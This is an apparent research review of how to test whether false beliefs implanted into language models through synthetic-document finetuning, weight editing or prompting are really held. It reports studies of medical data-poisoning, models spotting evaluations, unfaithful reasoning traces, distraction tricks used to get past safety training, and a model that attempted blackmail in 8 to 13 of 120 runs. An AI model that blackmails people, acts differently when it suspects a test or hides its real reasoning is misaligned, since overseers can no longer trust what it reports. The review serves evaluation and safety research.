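In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that read images and found reasoning traces in which the model openly rejects an edit. In one example, the photograph shows the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, and the edit says it is Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looked almost perfect under teacher forcing, but when the model Vision-R1 wrote freely, it identified the building in its trace and rejected the edit.

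Huang and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Grounded Success, which counts an edit as successful only if the model's answer matches the edit and the reasoning in its trace uses the edit to reach that answer. Vision-R1 scored up to 99 points lower on this measure than under teacher forcing. For LLaVA-1.5, which writes no reasoning trace, the gap stayed below 23 points.

Disbelief doesn't explain all of that gap. The 99-point figure comes from the editing method WISE, which left 68% of Vision-R1's outputs garbled or repetitive. A model without a built-in reasoning stage can also reject an edit. When the researchers put the new fact in the prompt and the image contradicted it, Qwen2.5-VL, which is such a model, succeeded only 6% of the time on new photographs of the same subject, compared with 11% for Vision-R1. The image also gave the model evidence against the new fact, which a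 cake model would have only if the user pasted in an ordinary recipe.

A new fact can also disrupt the reasoning around it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared models' reasoning paths on 300 multi-hop questions before and after a fact in the prompt changed. On a scale where 1 means the path kept its structure, no editing method scored above 0.65. A model may therefore give a wrong final answer because its reasoning was disrupted, even if it accepted the new fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an edited model correctly names the new prime minister but can't use that fact to answer a question about the prime minister's party.

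### Reasoning about the listed options

A reasoning model answering a multiple-choice question can reason about the options as well as the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured how much this helps across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored at least 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote an answer with no options. OpenAI's o3 had less room to gain because it already scored 77% without options.

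Lucky guesses explain only part of this. Nearly every model did better with options than its free-form score plus random guessing would predict. Reasoning models worked out an answer and then picked the closest option in only about 23% of the cases where they got the multiple-choice version right and the free-form version wrong, so that strategy also explains only part of it. Some of the gain came from clues in the options. Given the options without the question, Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance, and the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest model without built-in reasoning.

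These clues, which point to the right answer in an exam, could raise or lower the score in a belief test. A model that reasons about "350°F or 450°F" might decide that the question is about a common baking error and pick 350°F, or it might pick 450°F because a surprising answer would explain why the question was asked.

When MCQ Knowledge leaves out the true answer, adding "none of the above" lets the model reject the other options, but Raman and colleagues' results suggest that this only partly solves the problem. When "none of the above" was correct, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it 58% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, though it may not have known the right answer to all of those questions. Reasoning models can also choose it too often. Shown the options without the question, they picked it 56% of the time, although it was correct in only 25% of cases, apparently because they treated the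 item as a trick question.

Raman and colleagues recommend having the model reason about the question before it sees the options, then reply with one letter without reasoning again. Multiple-choice scores obtained this way still predicted free-form performance well. Many reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, but Qwen3 models can.

There is little evidence on how reasoning affects answers to two-option questions about implanted claims, because Slocum and colleagues' length experiments didn't include MCQ Distinguish. The Qwen 3 models' lower scores on MCQ Distinguish came with reasoning off, and the researchers mention no such drop with reasoning on. So reasoning may have raised the implanted score, perhaps only by making the models better at handling the format.

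To find out, researchers could ask about the same details in both formats, with and without reasoning. The results might look like this:

| | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| No options | 75% | 73% |
| 350°F and 450°F listed | 72% | 45% |

In this invented example, reasoning lowers the free-form score by 2 points and the two-option score by 27. The list of options and the reasoning each have little effect alone, but together they lead the model back to the true answer. If the two-option score recovered when the model reasoned before seeing the list, that would confirm that the drop depends on reasoning with the options in view.

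### What a trace can leave out

Researchers call a trace faithful if the steps in it match the process that produced the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that models' chains of thought often contain false claims about why they gave an answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about newer models.

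*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that reasoning models' traces are generally more faithful than those of ordinary models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study of three reasoning models that reached a similar result, but only for one kind of misleading hint. It also warns that a trace can look faithful and still omit an important factor.

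A reasoning trace can affect a model's answer even if it doesn't fully explain it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial snippets into the traces of three reasoning models, across 45,000 samples. The snippets reliably changed the models' answers, but the models tended not to report this influence.

The same method would work on the cake model. Researchers could insert "most recipes say 350°F" early in its reasoning trace and count how often the final answer changes, then run the same test on a fact the model learned in ordinary training. The comparison wouldn't depend on the model explaining itself honestly.

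*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) uses finetuning to study whether reasoning models' answers come from memory or from the reasoning they write. It trains models on wrong answers, which is close to implanting a belief. A model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F could retrieve that temperature from memory and then write several paragraphs about caramelisation to justify it. Doubts in a reasoning trace are therefore fairly good evidence that the model can still find reasons against the claim, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model has no doubts.

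Training can weaken this evidence further. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model using a judge that read both the trace and the answer, and they accept that this makes high belief scores harder to trust. Ordinary SDF avoids this problem because it doesn't reward particular traces.

### Scoring a trace that doubts the claim

Suppose the cake model writes 100 answers, and researchers label the trace and the answer separately:

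| Trace | Answers 450°F | Answers 350°F |
|---|---|---|
| Supports 450°F throughout | 60 | 0 |
| Weighs both, settles on 450°F | 15 | 0 |
| Settles on 350°F | 5 | 20 |

The implanted belief rate is 80% if only the answers are counted. A judge that reads the trace and answer together might label the 20 mixed responses in the second and third rows ambiguous. If the researchers discard those responses, the rate is 60 / 80 = 75%. If they count them as belief in the truth, it is 60%.

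It is better to score the position the model reaches at the end of its trace. The 15 responses that weigh both temperatures and settle on 450°F should count as belief, because a model can recall what most recipes recommend without agreeing with it. The 5 that settle on 350°F and then answer 450°F shouldn't count as belief, but they should be reported separately from ambiguous responses, since the model may be giving the answer it predicts someone wants. Researchers could report these results as 75% belief and 5% contradiction.

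They should also report how many traces mention 350°F, which here is 40 out of 100. If training on more documents cut that number to 25 while the answers stayed at 80%, the extra training would have changed what the model considers before answering, but a score based only on answers would not show the change.

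## Whether the model uses the belief in its work

A reasoning trace is still part of an answer to a question about the claim, but most uses of implanted beliefs involve the model doing a task. A model that says 450°F whenever someone asks about cakes could still write 350°F into a program that controls an oven. To check this, researchers give the model a task that depends on the claim, without asking about the claim directly.

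Slocum and colleagues tested this with downstream tasks, causal questions and Fermi questions. For the cake claim, these ask for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery and a bakery's maintenance budget. The downstream prompts also list tools and realistic requirements. The budget question tests the belief least directly, because the answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

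The oven code requires the temperature itself, but the budget also depends on guesses about wages, prices and the number of ovens, so the final figure is very weak evidence about the belief. Suppose hotter ovens raise the budget by 20%, and a model's repeated estimates typically vary by a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.7 in the natural logarithm). Researchers would need about 230 estimates from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having a judge model check the working for a stated detail, such as ovens running at 450°F, takes far less effort.

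### Results for 24 claims

Prompting and SDF both made Llama 3.3 70B use the implanted claims in all three tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. On the downstream tasks, prompted and SDF models had high implanted belief rates in every category except egregious claims. For events after the knowledge cutoff, the unedited model's answers often already fit the false version, so less of the score came from the implanting.

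The SDF result is more surprising because the model had trained on texts like articles and textbooks, which look nothing like a request with a list of tools. Some of the effects also extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on inverse-cube gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

AlphaEdit often implanted one part of a story without the rest, and giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. Gu and colleagues had found that a smaller model edited with AlphaEdit wrote the new answer, and picked it from a list, nearly 80% of the time. Their facts had short answers and the cake story has many parts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, success on short questions seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model will use the edited belief in a task.

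Slocum and colleagues published transcripts for the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios, and that Elena Marconi, an invented researcher, discovered this effect in 2018.

| Request | SDF | Prompting | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a trading algorithm | Builds the theory into the code and cites Marconi | Does the same | Uses Fibonacci price levels but not the theory |
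| Plan a master's course in finance | Recommends psychology and neuroscience, citing the theory | Does the same | Recommends a balance and doesn't mention the theory |
| Estimate tuition revenue from courses combining psychology and finance | $66 million, citing the theory | $23 million, citing the theory | $23 million, without the theory |

Real traders also use Fibonacci price levels, so finding these levels in the edited model's code isn't evidence that the edit worked. The name of an invented researcher is much better evidence. The judge also has to read the working, because in the last row the prompted and edited models reached almost the same figure, although only one of them had used the claim.

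### Varied documents

Direct questions can miss a real difference. The clearest case is an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of 40,000 documents, the least diverse being paraphrases of the universe context. More diversity barely changed scores on direct questions but greatly raised them on indirect tests.

A researcher who asked only direct questions would have concluded that paraphrases work as well as documents, and would probably have chosen paraphrases because they are simpler to produce. The resulting model could have repeated the cake story when asked but not used it when writing a recipe. Removing the answer options wouldn't have exposed this problem, because a free-form question about oven temperature still cues the model to retrieve the relevant fact.

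Slocum and colleagues think varied documents work better because they force the model to connect the claim with its existing knowledge. This is plausible, because a kitchen manual or an equipment catalogue uses the baking temperature to explain something else, while a paraphrase just states it as a fact about cakes. To predict the manual's text, the model has to learn what follows from the temperature.

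Sutradhar and Roger got a similar result when they added short questions and answers, with no reasoning, to their training data. The answers followed the false fact in the prompt, but training on them didn't teach the model to use such facts in tasks.

Translation is a weaker test of how far a belief spreads. Slocum and colleagues' documents were all in English, yet the models gave the implanted answers just as often when the direct questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. The belief wasn't tied to particular English words. But a translated question is still a direct question about the fact, so a model trained on paraphrases might pass this test as well.

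### Beliefs next to the implanted one

If a model really accepts a claim, it should find the claim's consequences more likely. The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this by training Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents for three egregious claims. It measured belief with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

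For each claim, the author prepared 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. For example, the claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 would make it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The table gives the average change in the probe's score after training, in points out of 100.

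| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake tips | 3B | +53 | +27 | −6 |
| Cake tips | 8B | +38 | −2 | −5 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | +9 | −6 | −3 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3B | +21 | +10 | −22 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 8B | +54 | +16 | −26 |

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far the consequences should move. If R is the implanted claim and B is a consequence, and training doesn't change how strongly B depends on R, then

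change in P(B) = change in P(R) × [P(B | R) − P(B | not R)].

For the arithmetic claim in the 8B model, the term in brackets would be 16/54, or about 0.3. If the cake claim had similarly strong consequences, their scores should have risen by about 0.3 × 38 ≈ 11 points, but they fell by 2. The belief seems not to have spread beyond the claim the model was trained on. The dwarf planet result is much less informative because that claim already scored 0.85 on the probe before training. It had little room to rise, and the formula predicts a change of only about 3 points in its consequences.

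The 3B model's beliefs spread more, but its scores for unrelated statements changed too, so part of the spread may be a general disturbance of its scores. Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the average scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, this gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75.

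These results come from small models and short lists of statements, and a probe's score doesn't measure behaviour. Slocum and colleagues got their better results from a 70B model. But the cake result in the 8B model is a reason not to assume that implanting a claim also implants its consequences.

### Facts that change opinions but not conduct

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, gives more direct evidence against SDF. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks. Training on political conversations did affect a downstream task. The paper concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions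 more readily than implanting facts through documents.

The disagreement with Slocum and colleagues may come from what each study implanted. A model can use a baking temperature directly when it writes code for an oven, but a fact about factory farming doesn't determine what the model should do unless the model also has a particular attitude toward it. Conversations can supply that attitude along with the fact.

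Conversations don't seem to have a general advantage for implanting facts. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on synthetic chats, which worked about as well as documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation. When it learned to predict only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, belief was lower. So the ICML result is probably most relevant to people who want to change a model's conduct by changing its opinions, because they could see a large change in its answers without any change in its work.

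The mismatch can also go the other way. One model acted on a false fact that it rejected when asked to compare the true and false accounts.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Multiple-choice scores can look normal even when a model has become more dangerous. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular language-model training dataset, by planting false medical information in it. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made the resulting models more likely to write harmful medical text. Yet the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models.

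The main problem is probably that few questions cover the poisoned topics, rather than the multiple-choice format. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, five of which concern those topics. If a model goes from answering all five correctly to answering all five wrongly, its score falls by half a percentage point. The standard error of a 60% score on such an exam is about 1.5 points, so nobody would notice the drop. They would miss it too if the same questions had free-form answers.

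All 40 questions in an MCQ Distinguish test are about the implanted claim, so the test would have a good chance of detecting planted misinformation if it changed the model's answers on that subject. But a hospital, unlike researchers who implant a belief themselves, doesn't know which claims an attacker has planted, so it doesn't know what to ask about.

General benchmarks still help check what else the training changed. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited false biomedical facts directly into a model's weights while leaving its performance on other biomedical tasks intact. A normal benchmark score is desirable after a narrow edit, but it is no evidence of whether the edit worked.

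### Whether multiple choice looks like a test

A model's answers to direct questions could also differ from its behavior in tasks because a list of lettered options looks like an exam. If the model treats exams differently from ordinary requests, its choice between 350°F and 450°F may not predict what it does for a user.

Models can use a prompt's format as a clue that it is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models decide whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and explain why. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but around 60% of those given by models with about 12 to 14 billion. Most of the larger models' other reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

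Singh and Chaudhary also measured which words most influenced the decision. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, and multiple-choice markers were prominent among them. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for only about 45%. But the researchers had told the models to look for signs of a test. A model answering a question about cakes without that instruction may never check whether the question is a test.

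A model that recognizes a test question could conclude that the question resembles something from an exam or benchmark, or that the user is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) labels these two conclusions separately in reasoning traces. The first might push the model towards the textbook answer, 350°F. The second might push it towards the answer the tester seems to want, which after training on 40,000 documents could well be 450°F.

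There is little evidence that either conclusion changes many answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ordinary and test-like versions of prompts in six scenarios. Test-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds or thousands of characters, made it hedge more and changed how well it kept to the required format. Any gains in accuracy were small and inconsistent. If belief tests work the same way, the exam format would mostly affect the style of a free-form answer and seldom reverse a choice between two temperatures. But the study tested only one 2025 model, and its questions didn't set an implanted answer against an older one.

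Tasks can look artificial too. The prompt about the trading algorithm lists five tools with names like "behavioral_modeling_toolkit", and Singh and Chaudhary's models treated invented names as a sign of a test. A realistic scenario may raise less suspicion. Sutradhar and Roger put a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B in charge of a fictional company's email and gave it a chance to blackmail an executive. It called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs.

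The model attempted blackmail in 8 of 120 runs when it was given a false fact saying that the mailbox was a live corporate account, and in 13 of 120 runs without the fact, which is not a clear difference. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the fact. A task can reveal a belief only if the belief would change what the model does, and the model had rarely suspected a test even without the fact.

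A simple check for an exam effect would be to put the same two options in an ordinary request. For example, a user might say that their oven has only two working settings, 350°F and 450°F, and ask which to use for a sponge cake. If the model gives the implanted answer about as often here as with lettered options, the multiple-choice format isn't causing the difference between its test answers and its work.

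### Going along with the task

A model can also use a false claim because the task seems to call for it. The trading prompt already includes a large part of the implanted claim. It mentions that retail traders "seem to cluster orders around certain percentage-based retracement levels" and asks whether modelling this behaviour would help. A model with no view on the subject might build the feature because the client appears to want it.

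Slocum and colleagues told their judge to discount this sort of compliance, but their results show that the problem is serious. Prompted models, which may only be complying, used the claims in tasks about as well as SDF models did, so we can't tell belief from obedience by high task scores alone.

The objection is weaker for SDF models, because nothing in their prompt tells them to accept the claim. When the SDF model cites Marconi's research in its plan for the trading algorithm, the request doesn't mention Marconi, so the name must have come from training. The model isn't just going along with what the user said, though it could still be repeating its training documents without believing them.

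For claims in the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger don't count answers that cite the prompt, which excludes much of the compliance. When they ran the same three kinds of test on their 25 facts, the ordinary prompted model scored near zero on all three because it almost always said where the fact came from. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B trained on thousands of facts, went along with new ones in about 90% of its answers to simple questions, but did so without citing the prompt in 20% or fewer.

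The rule isn't fully reliable, partly because questions can hint that there is a source to follow. One Fermi question asks for the number of years between Facebook's founding and Python's invention, "based on this account". The model's reasoning gives the false date for Python "as per the given account", and the judge still counted the answer as belief. The rule may also be too strict, since a model could believe a claim and still mention where it read it.

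Researchers can measure the effect of a hint by writing each task with and without it. The hinted version might ask for oven presets that include a "professional high-heat cake mode", and the plain version just for presets for bread, cake and pizza. Suppose the unedited model writes 450°F for the cake in 30% of the hinted tasks and none of the plain ones. If the trained model does so in 85% of the hinted tasks and 55% of the plain ones, training has raised both rates by 55 points, and the model uses the claim without a hint. If the trained model's rates are 85% and 5%, the gain on the hinted tasks is the same, but training has mainly made the model more likely to follow the hint.

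## Questioning that pushes back against the belief

A user may well object to a recipe that calls for a 450°F oven. An implanted belief is not much use in a long task if the model drops it at the first objection, so researchers also argue with the model and check what it says afterwards. Slocum and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same questions and judge model as for Open-Ended Belief.

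### Five kinds of challenge

In the simplest challenge, a system prompt warns the model that its recent finetuning included something false and tells it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the critique test, the researchers show the model a text containing the claim and ask what is false in it. In the debate, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spends four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim is wrong.

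The paper's appendix has two more tests. In one, the researchers confront the model with an outside fact that contradicts the claim. For the cake claim, this might be that home cooks get good results at 350°F every day. In the other, they surround the question with two to ten distracting clauses, a trick people use to get past a model's safety training. If SDF had only taught the model to repeat the claim automatically when asked a plain question, the distraction might stop it from doing so.

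| Challenge | SDF models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false training | Slight drop in belief | Large drop |
| Critique of a text | Belief holds, except on the least plausible claims | Large drop |
| Four-turn debate | Belief holds for most types of claim | Often give up the claim |
| Contradicting fact | Belief holds | – |
| Distracting clauses | No drop | – |

AlphaEdit also failed under pressure, but its models often held the implanted belief only weakly to begin with. The SDF models did worst on egregious claims. On the others, they often argued back, using details from the universe context to try to persuade their opponent. When the researchers pointed out a contradiction, the models tended to reply that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding", which let them keep both the claim and the fact that contradicted it.

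The researchers warned the model in increasing detail. They first told it only to scrutinise its knowledge, then added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and finally that someone had finetuned it to believe something false. The added detail lowered SDF models' belief slightly and prompted models' belief greatly. Pasting a blog post about SDF into the system prompt had no effect on the SDF models.

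The comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because a prompted model can treat the warning as cancelling the earlier instruction. The large drop is still good evidence that the model's answers depended on that instruction.

### The Kansas referendum

In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the implanted version, the amendment passed by 52% to 48% and immediately triggered a ban on abortion after six weeks of pregnancy. The vote took place before Llama's knowledge cutoff, so its training data probably included the real result.

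After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information", and gave the invented margin. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered that voters had defeated it.

For the critique, the researchers showed each model an answer containing the false result, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked for a falsehood in it. The prompted model found the error and gave the real figure of 59%. The SDF model made a confused objection about a minor detail, whether the six-week ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

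The debate was less decisive. The SDF model attributed the amendment's narrow win to high rural turnout and a campaign about "reasonable restrictions", both from the universe context. It praised its opponent's analysis but never changed its claim about the result. The prompted model apologised, insisted that the amendment "did indeed pass", and finally admitted that its account was "problematic", but it never said that the amendment had failed.

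This opponent wasn't very demanding. In the debate with the SDF model, it mostly argued that a narrow win couldn't have such large legal effects, which is a weak argument because an amendment that passes narrowly still passes. It never said that voters had rejected the amendment, and by its last message it was discussing what the amendment's passage might mean for other states. The debate shows that the model can defend its story against complaints about plausibility. An opponent who cited the 59% vote would have tested the belief much harder.

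### Finding the error in someone else's text

Some egregious claims, such as inverse-cube gravity, hold up under direct questions but fail the critique test. Slocum and colleagues also had the model answer a question in line with the implanted claim, then asked it to identify any falsehoods in that answer and answer again. Belief in egregious claims again fell substantially, and in some cases it fell moderately further when the researchers said that another model had written the answer.

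Who wrote a recipe doesn't change the evidence about how to bake a cake. If a model corrects 450°F in another model's recipe but not in its own, it may be avoiding contradicting itself, or it may treat another model's text as more likely to contain mistakes. In either case, the correction shows that the model still has access to its original knowledge, even if it recommends 450°F when a user asks.

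A two-option question wouldn't reveal this, since it gives the model no text to correct and no author to blame. But researchers could turn the critique into a forced choice by listing five statements from the cake text, four of them true, and asking which one is false. The model then couldn't answer with a vague objection, as it did in the Kansas case. The unedited model should take the same test as a baseline.

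### What a search result can do

Evidence had a much larger effect than argument. Slocum and colleagues set the SDF model up as an agent with a web search tool and wrote the start of its response to include a completed search. The search returned the full true universe context, which for the cake claim was several paragraphs about baking at 350°F. Belief in the implanted claims fell sharply.

The SDF models' support for the true claims after their search is only weak evidence that they had never believed the false ones. The researchers also gave the unedited model a search result, this one containing the *false* universe context. For most types of claim, it then supported the false version about as often as the SDF models had supported the true one. This doesn't mean that the unedited model had never believed in 350°F, since both models were deferring to an apparently authoritative source.

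The effect depended on where the evidence appeared. The same text influenced the model least in the system prompt, more when a user presented it with growing confidence and authority, and most as a web page the agent found. Even in the system prompt, it changed the model's answers substantially.

Deferring to a search result is often sensible, because web pages can be newer and more detailed than what a model learned in training. But it is a practical problem for implanted beliefs, because an agent with a web browser could find the usual baking temperature in a single search.

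Comparing how far two beliefs move also requires some care with percentages. Suppose a search result cuts the SDF model's support for 450°F from 90% to 30%, and the opposite result cuts the unedited model's support for 350°F from 98% to 45%. The implanted belief falls by 60 points and the true one by 53. In log odds, the implanted belief moves by

ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ 3.0,

and the true one by

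ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 4.1.

By this measure the search result had a larger effect on the true belief, which ended higher only because it started higher.

### How easily models give up true beliefs

Several studies have tried to persuade models to abandon correct answers. In an early one, *The Earth is Flat because…* (2023), Xu, Lin and colleagues stated a falsehood, then spent up to three more turns repeating it or supporting it with logical, emotional or credential-based appeals. After each turn they asked a multiple-choice question with a "don't know" option, and they left the question out of the conversation history. They relied on this question because the models' replies often just agreed with the user. GPT-4 switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Llama 2 7B did so on 78.2%.

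Some of those switches may have been random errors, because a conversation ended at the first wrong answer. GPT-4 had answered every question correctly during selection but only 95.4% of them at the start of the test, when the sampling was slightly more random. If it made errors independently at that rate on each of four later checks, about 17% of its answers would change without any persuasion. The actual share is probably much lower, since most errors would fall on a few questions it answers unreliably, which the test drops at the start. A control with four turns of neutral conversation would have measured how often answers change without persuasion.

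Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, applied a similar design to six models, including the Llama 3.3 70B that Slocum and colleagues used. They measured belief with a separate yes-or-no question, scored by the probability of the first token. Within four turns, Llama had switched from right to wrong on 55% of general-knowledge questions and 87% of medical ones. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 16% and 57%.

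An SDF version of Llama that dropped its implanted claim in half of its debates might therefore hold that claim at least as firmly as the original model holds ordinary facts. The comparison is rough, because these persuaders pushed a specific wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence, while Claude mainly argued that the implanted story was inconsistent.

A system prompt telling the models to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised the share of answers they kept on questions where models had earlier given way, from 60% to 95% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13% to 39% for Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction contains no facts about the questions, so whether a model gives way must depend in large part on how it responds to an insistent user. Asking for a confidence score with each answer lowered resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

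When a user pushes back, a model's written and multiple-choice answers can disagree in either direction. Xu and colleagues saw models agree with the user in writing, sometimes without changing their multiple-choice answer, while Huang and colleagues warn that a model may reject the argument in writing and still switch its answer to the closed question. If a model with an implanted belief that cakes bake at 450°F writes "you're right, it should be 350°F" but then picks 450°F, its written agreement may only be politeness. Researchers should record both answers after every turn.

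Newer models resist pressure for longer but can still be talked out of well-established facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged 16 models on five such facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. Over 20 scripted turns, they gave no evidence against the facts, but appealed to friendship and trust and argued that a model can't really know anything because it has only its training data. Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement. Some of the models available in February 2026 rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on models from October 2025, but the sceptical arguments still worked.

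That study shows that true beliefs can fail, but it doesn't measure how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and marked a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of the five runs. Each model therefore had 100 chances to fail on each fact. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing each time would fail at least once on 63% of facts.

### Drift without an argument

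A belief can also change when nobody is challenging it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate, read or do research, and compared their views before and after. They measured stated beliefs by asking the models to choose between two positions, and behaviour by looking at which tools or actions the models chose in a task. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27% of political questions just from reading long texts.

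| Model and activity | Stated belief changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 55% | 41% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-5, research | 2% | 10% |
| Grok 4, research | 11% | 25% |

The closed question overstated how much GPT-5's behaviour changed after a debate and understated how much Claude's did. In persuasive conversations of up to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A multiple-choice question asked after the second round could therefore miss later changes in the model's behaviour.

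These were moral, safety and political questions, many without a correct answer, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A belief about an oven temperature may well be more stable. But a model that spends hours reading about baking will see 350°F many times. Researchers who need the implanted belief to last through such a task should test it at the end as well as the beginning.

### What one question predicts, and a fairer test

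A model's answer to a single multiple-choice question before any challenge predicts little about how well the belief will resist one. Prompted and SDF models can both give the implanted answer to a direct question, yet respond differently to the first warning. The chosen letter also doesn't show how strongly the model favored it. Suppose two models both answer "B" for 450°F, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 99%. If a challenge lowers the log odds of 450°F by 2, the first model falls to 17% and the second only to 93%.

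Huang and colleagues found that answers with lower initial confidence were more likely to change, so the probability a model gives its answer is a better guide to whether the answer will change than the letter it picks. But the starting probability doesn't show how far a particular challenge will move the odds, which seems to depend on how the researchers implanted the claim and who is objecting. The unedited model's two-option answers also help identify the implausible claims that are most likely to fail a critique.

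To interpret a failure, researchers need to challenge a true belief in the same way. The two beliefs should be equally plausible to the *altered* model, since the unedited model will nearly always favour the truth. A good match for the cake claim might be that Neapolitan pizza bakes at about 900°F, which is true but would surprise a home cook. If the altered model gives both temperatures 90% of the time, the researchers would then show it one search result that puts cakes at 350°F and another, equally detailed, that puts Neapolitan pizza at 500°F.

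If support falls to 30% for the cake claim and 35% for the pizza fact, the implanted belief is about as robust as the true one, since a 5-point difference is well within the noise with 40 questions on each. If support for the pizza fact stays at 80%, the implanted belief is much weaker, even though the two looked identical before the challenge. Using several true facts for each implanted claim would guard against one being a poor match. Repeating the pizza test on the unedited model would show whether the training had made the model more deferential in general.

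The control works less well for debates. An opponent arguing against 450°F can use real facts about baking, but one arguing against 900°F has to invent them. If the model gives up only the cake claim, it may be responding to better arguments. To separate the effect of recent training from the effect of falsehood, researchers could also implant a surprising *true* claim with the same kind of documents and have the opponent argue against it.

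## Telling belief from pretence

A model could pass most of the tests so far by pretending to hold the implanted belief. It might treat 450°F as the wrong temperature but interpret the situation as a request to act as if it were right, then answer accordingly in both multiple-choice questions and written recipes. One way to check whether a test would catch this is to tell an unedited model to pretend and see how it scores.

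### A model told to pretend that honey spoils

A researcher who repeated part of Wang and colleagues' work used SDF to implant a false claim in Llama 3.3 70B, with three passes over 10,000 documents. The claim was that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. (The sugar helps preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria.) Claude wrote 50 questions for each of four tests: MCQ Knowledge, MCQ Distinguish, Open-Ended Belief and Context Comparison. The SDF model scored between about 50% and 80% on each test, and the unedited model scored close to zero on nearly all of them.

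The researcher then tried to match those scores by prompting alone:

1. Stating the claim in the system prompt worked well only on MCQ Knowledge.
2. Next came ten worked examples, each with a common misconception in the system prompt, such as that glass is a slow-flowing liquid, and an answer that went along with it. These raised the Open-Ended Belief score a lot but did little for MCQ Distinguish.
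3. Replacing the misconceptions with blatant falsehoods, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, made the prompted model beat the SDF model on all four tests.
4. Finally, the researcher simply told the model to pretend that the false fact was true and to answer every question as if it were. It scored 100% on all four tests.

The third step is the most informative. The two sets of examples had the same form, but a model could take the misconceptions in the first set for honest mistakes. Nobody believes that the Pacific is smaller than a lake, so the second set was in effect an instruction to pretend. The researcher then gave that instruction explicitly.

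The pretending model still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also warned that it had just been finetuned on something false, or stated the true fact. Removing the answer options didn't help distinguish belief from pretence, and neither did letting the model compare full accounts of the true and false versions.

### A false positive for the test

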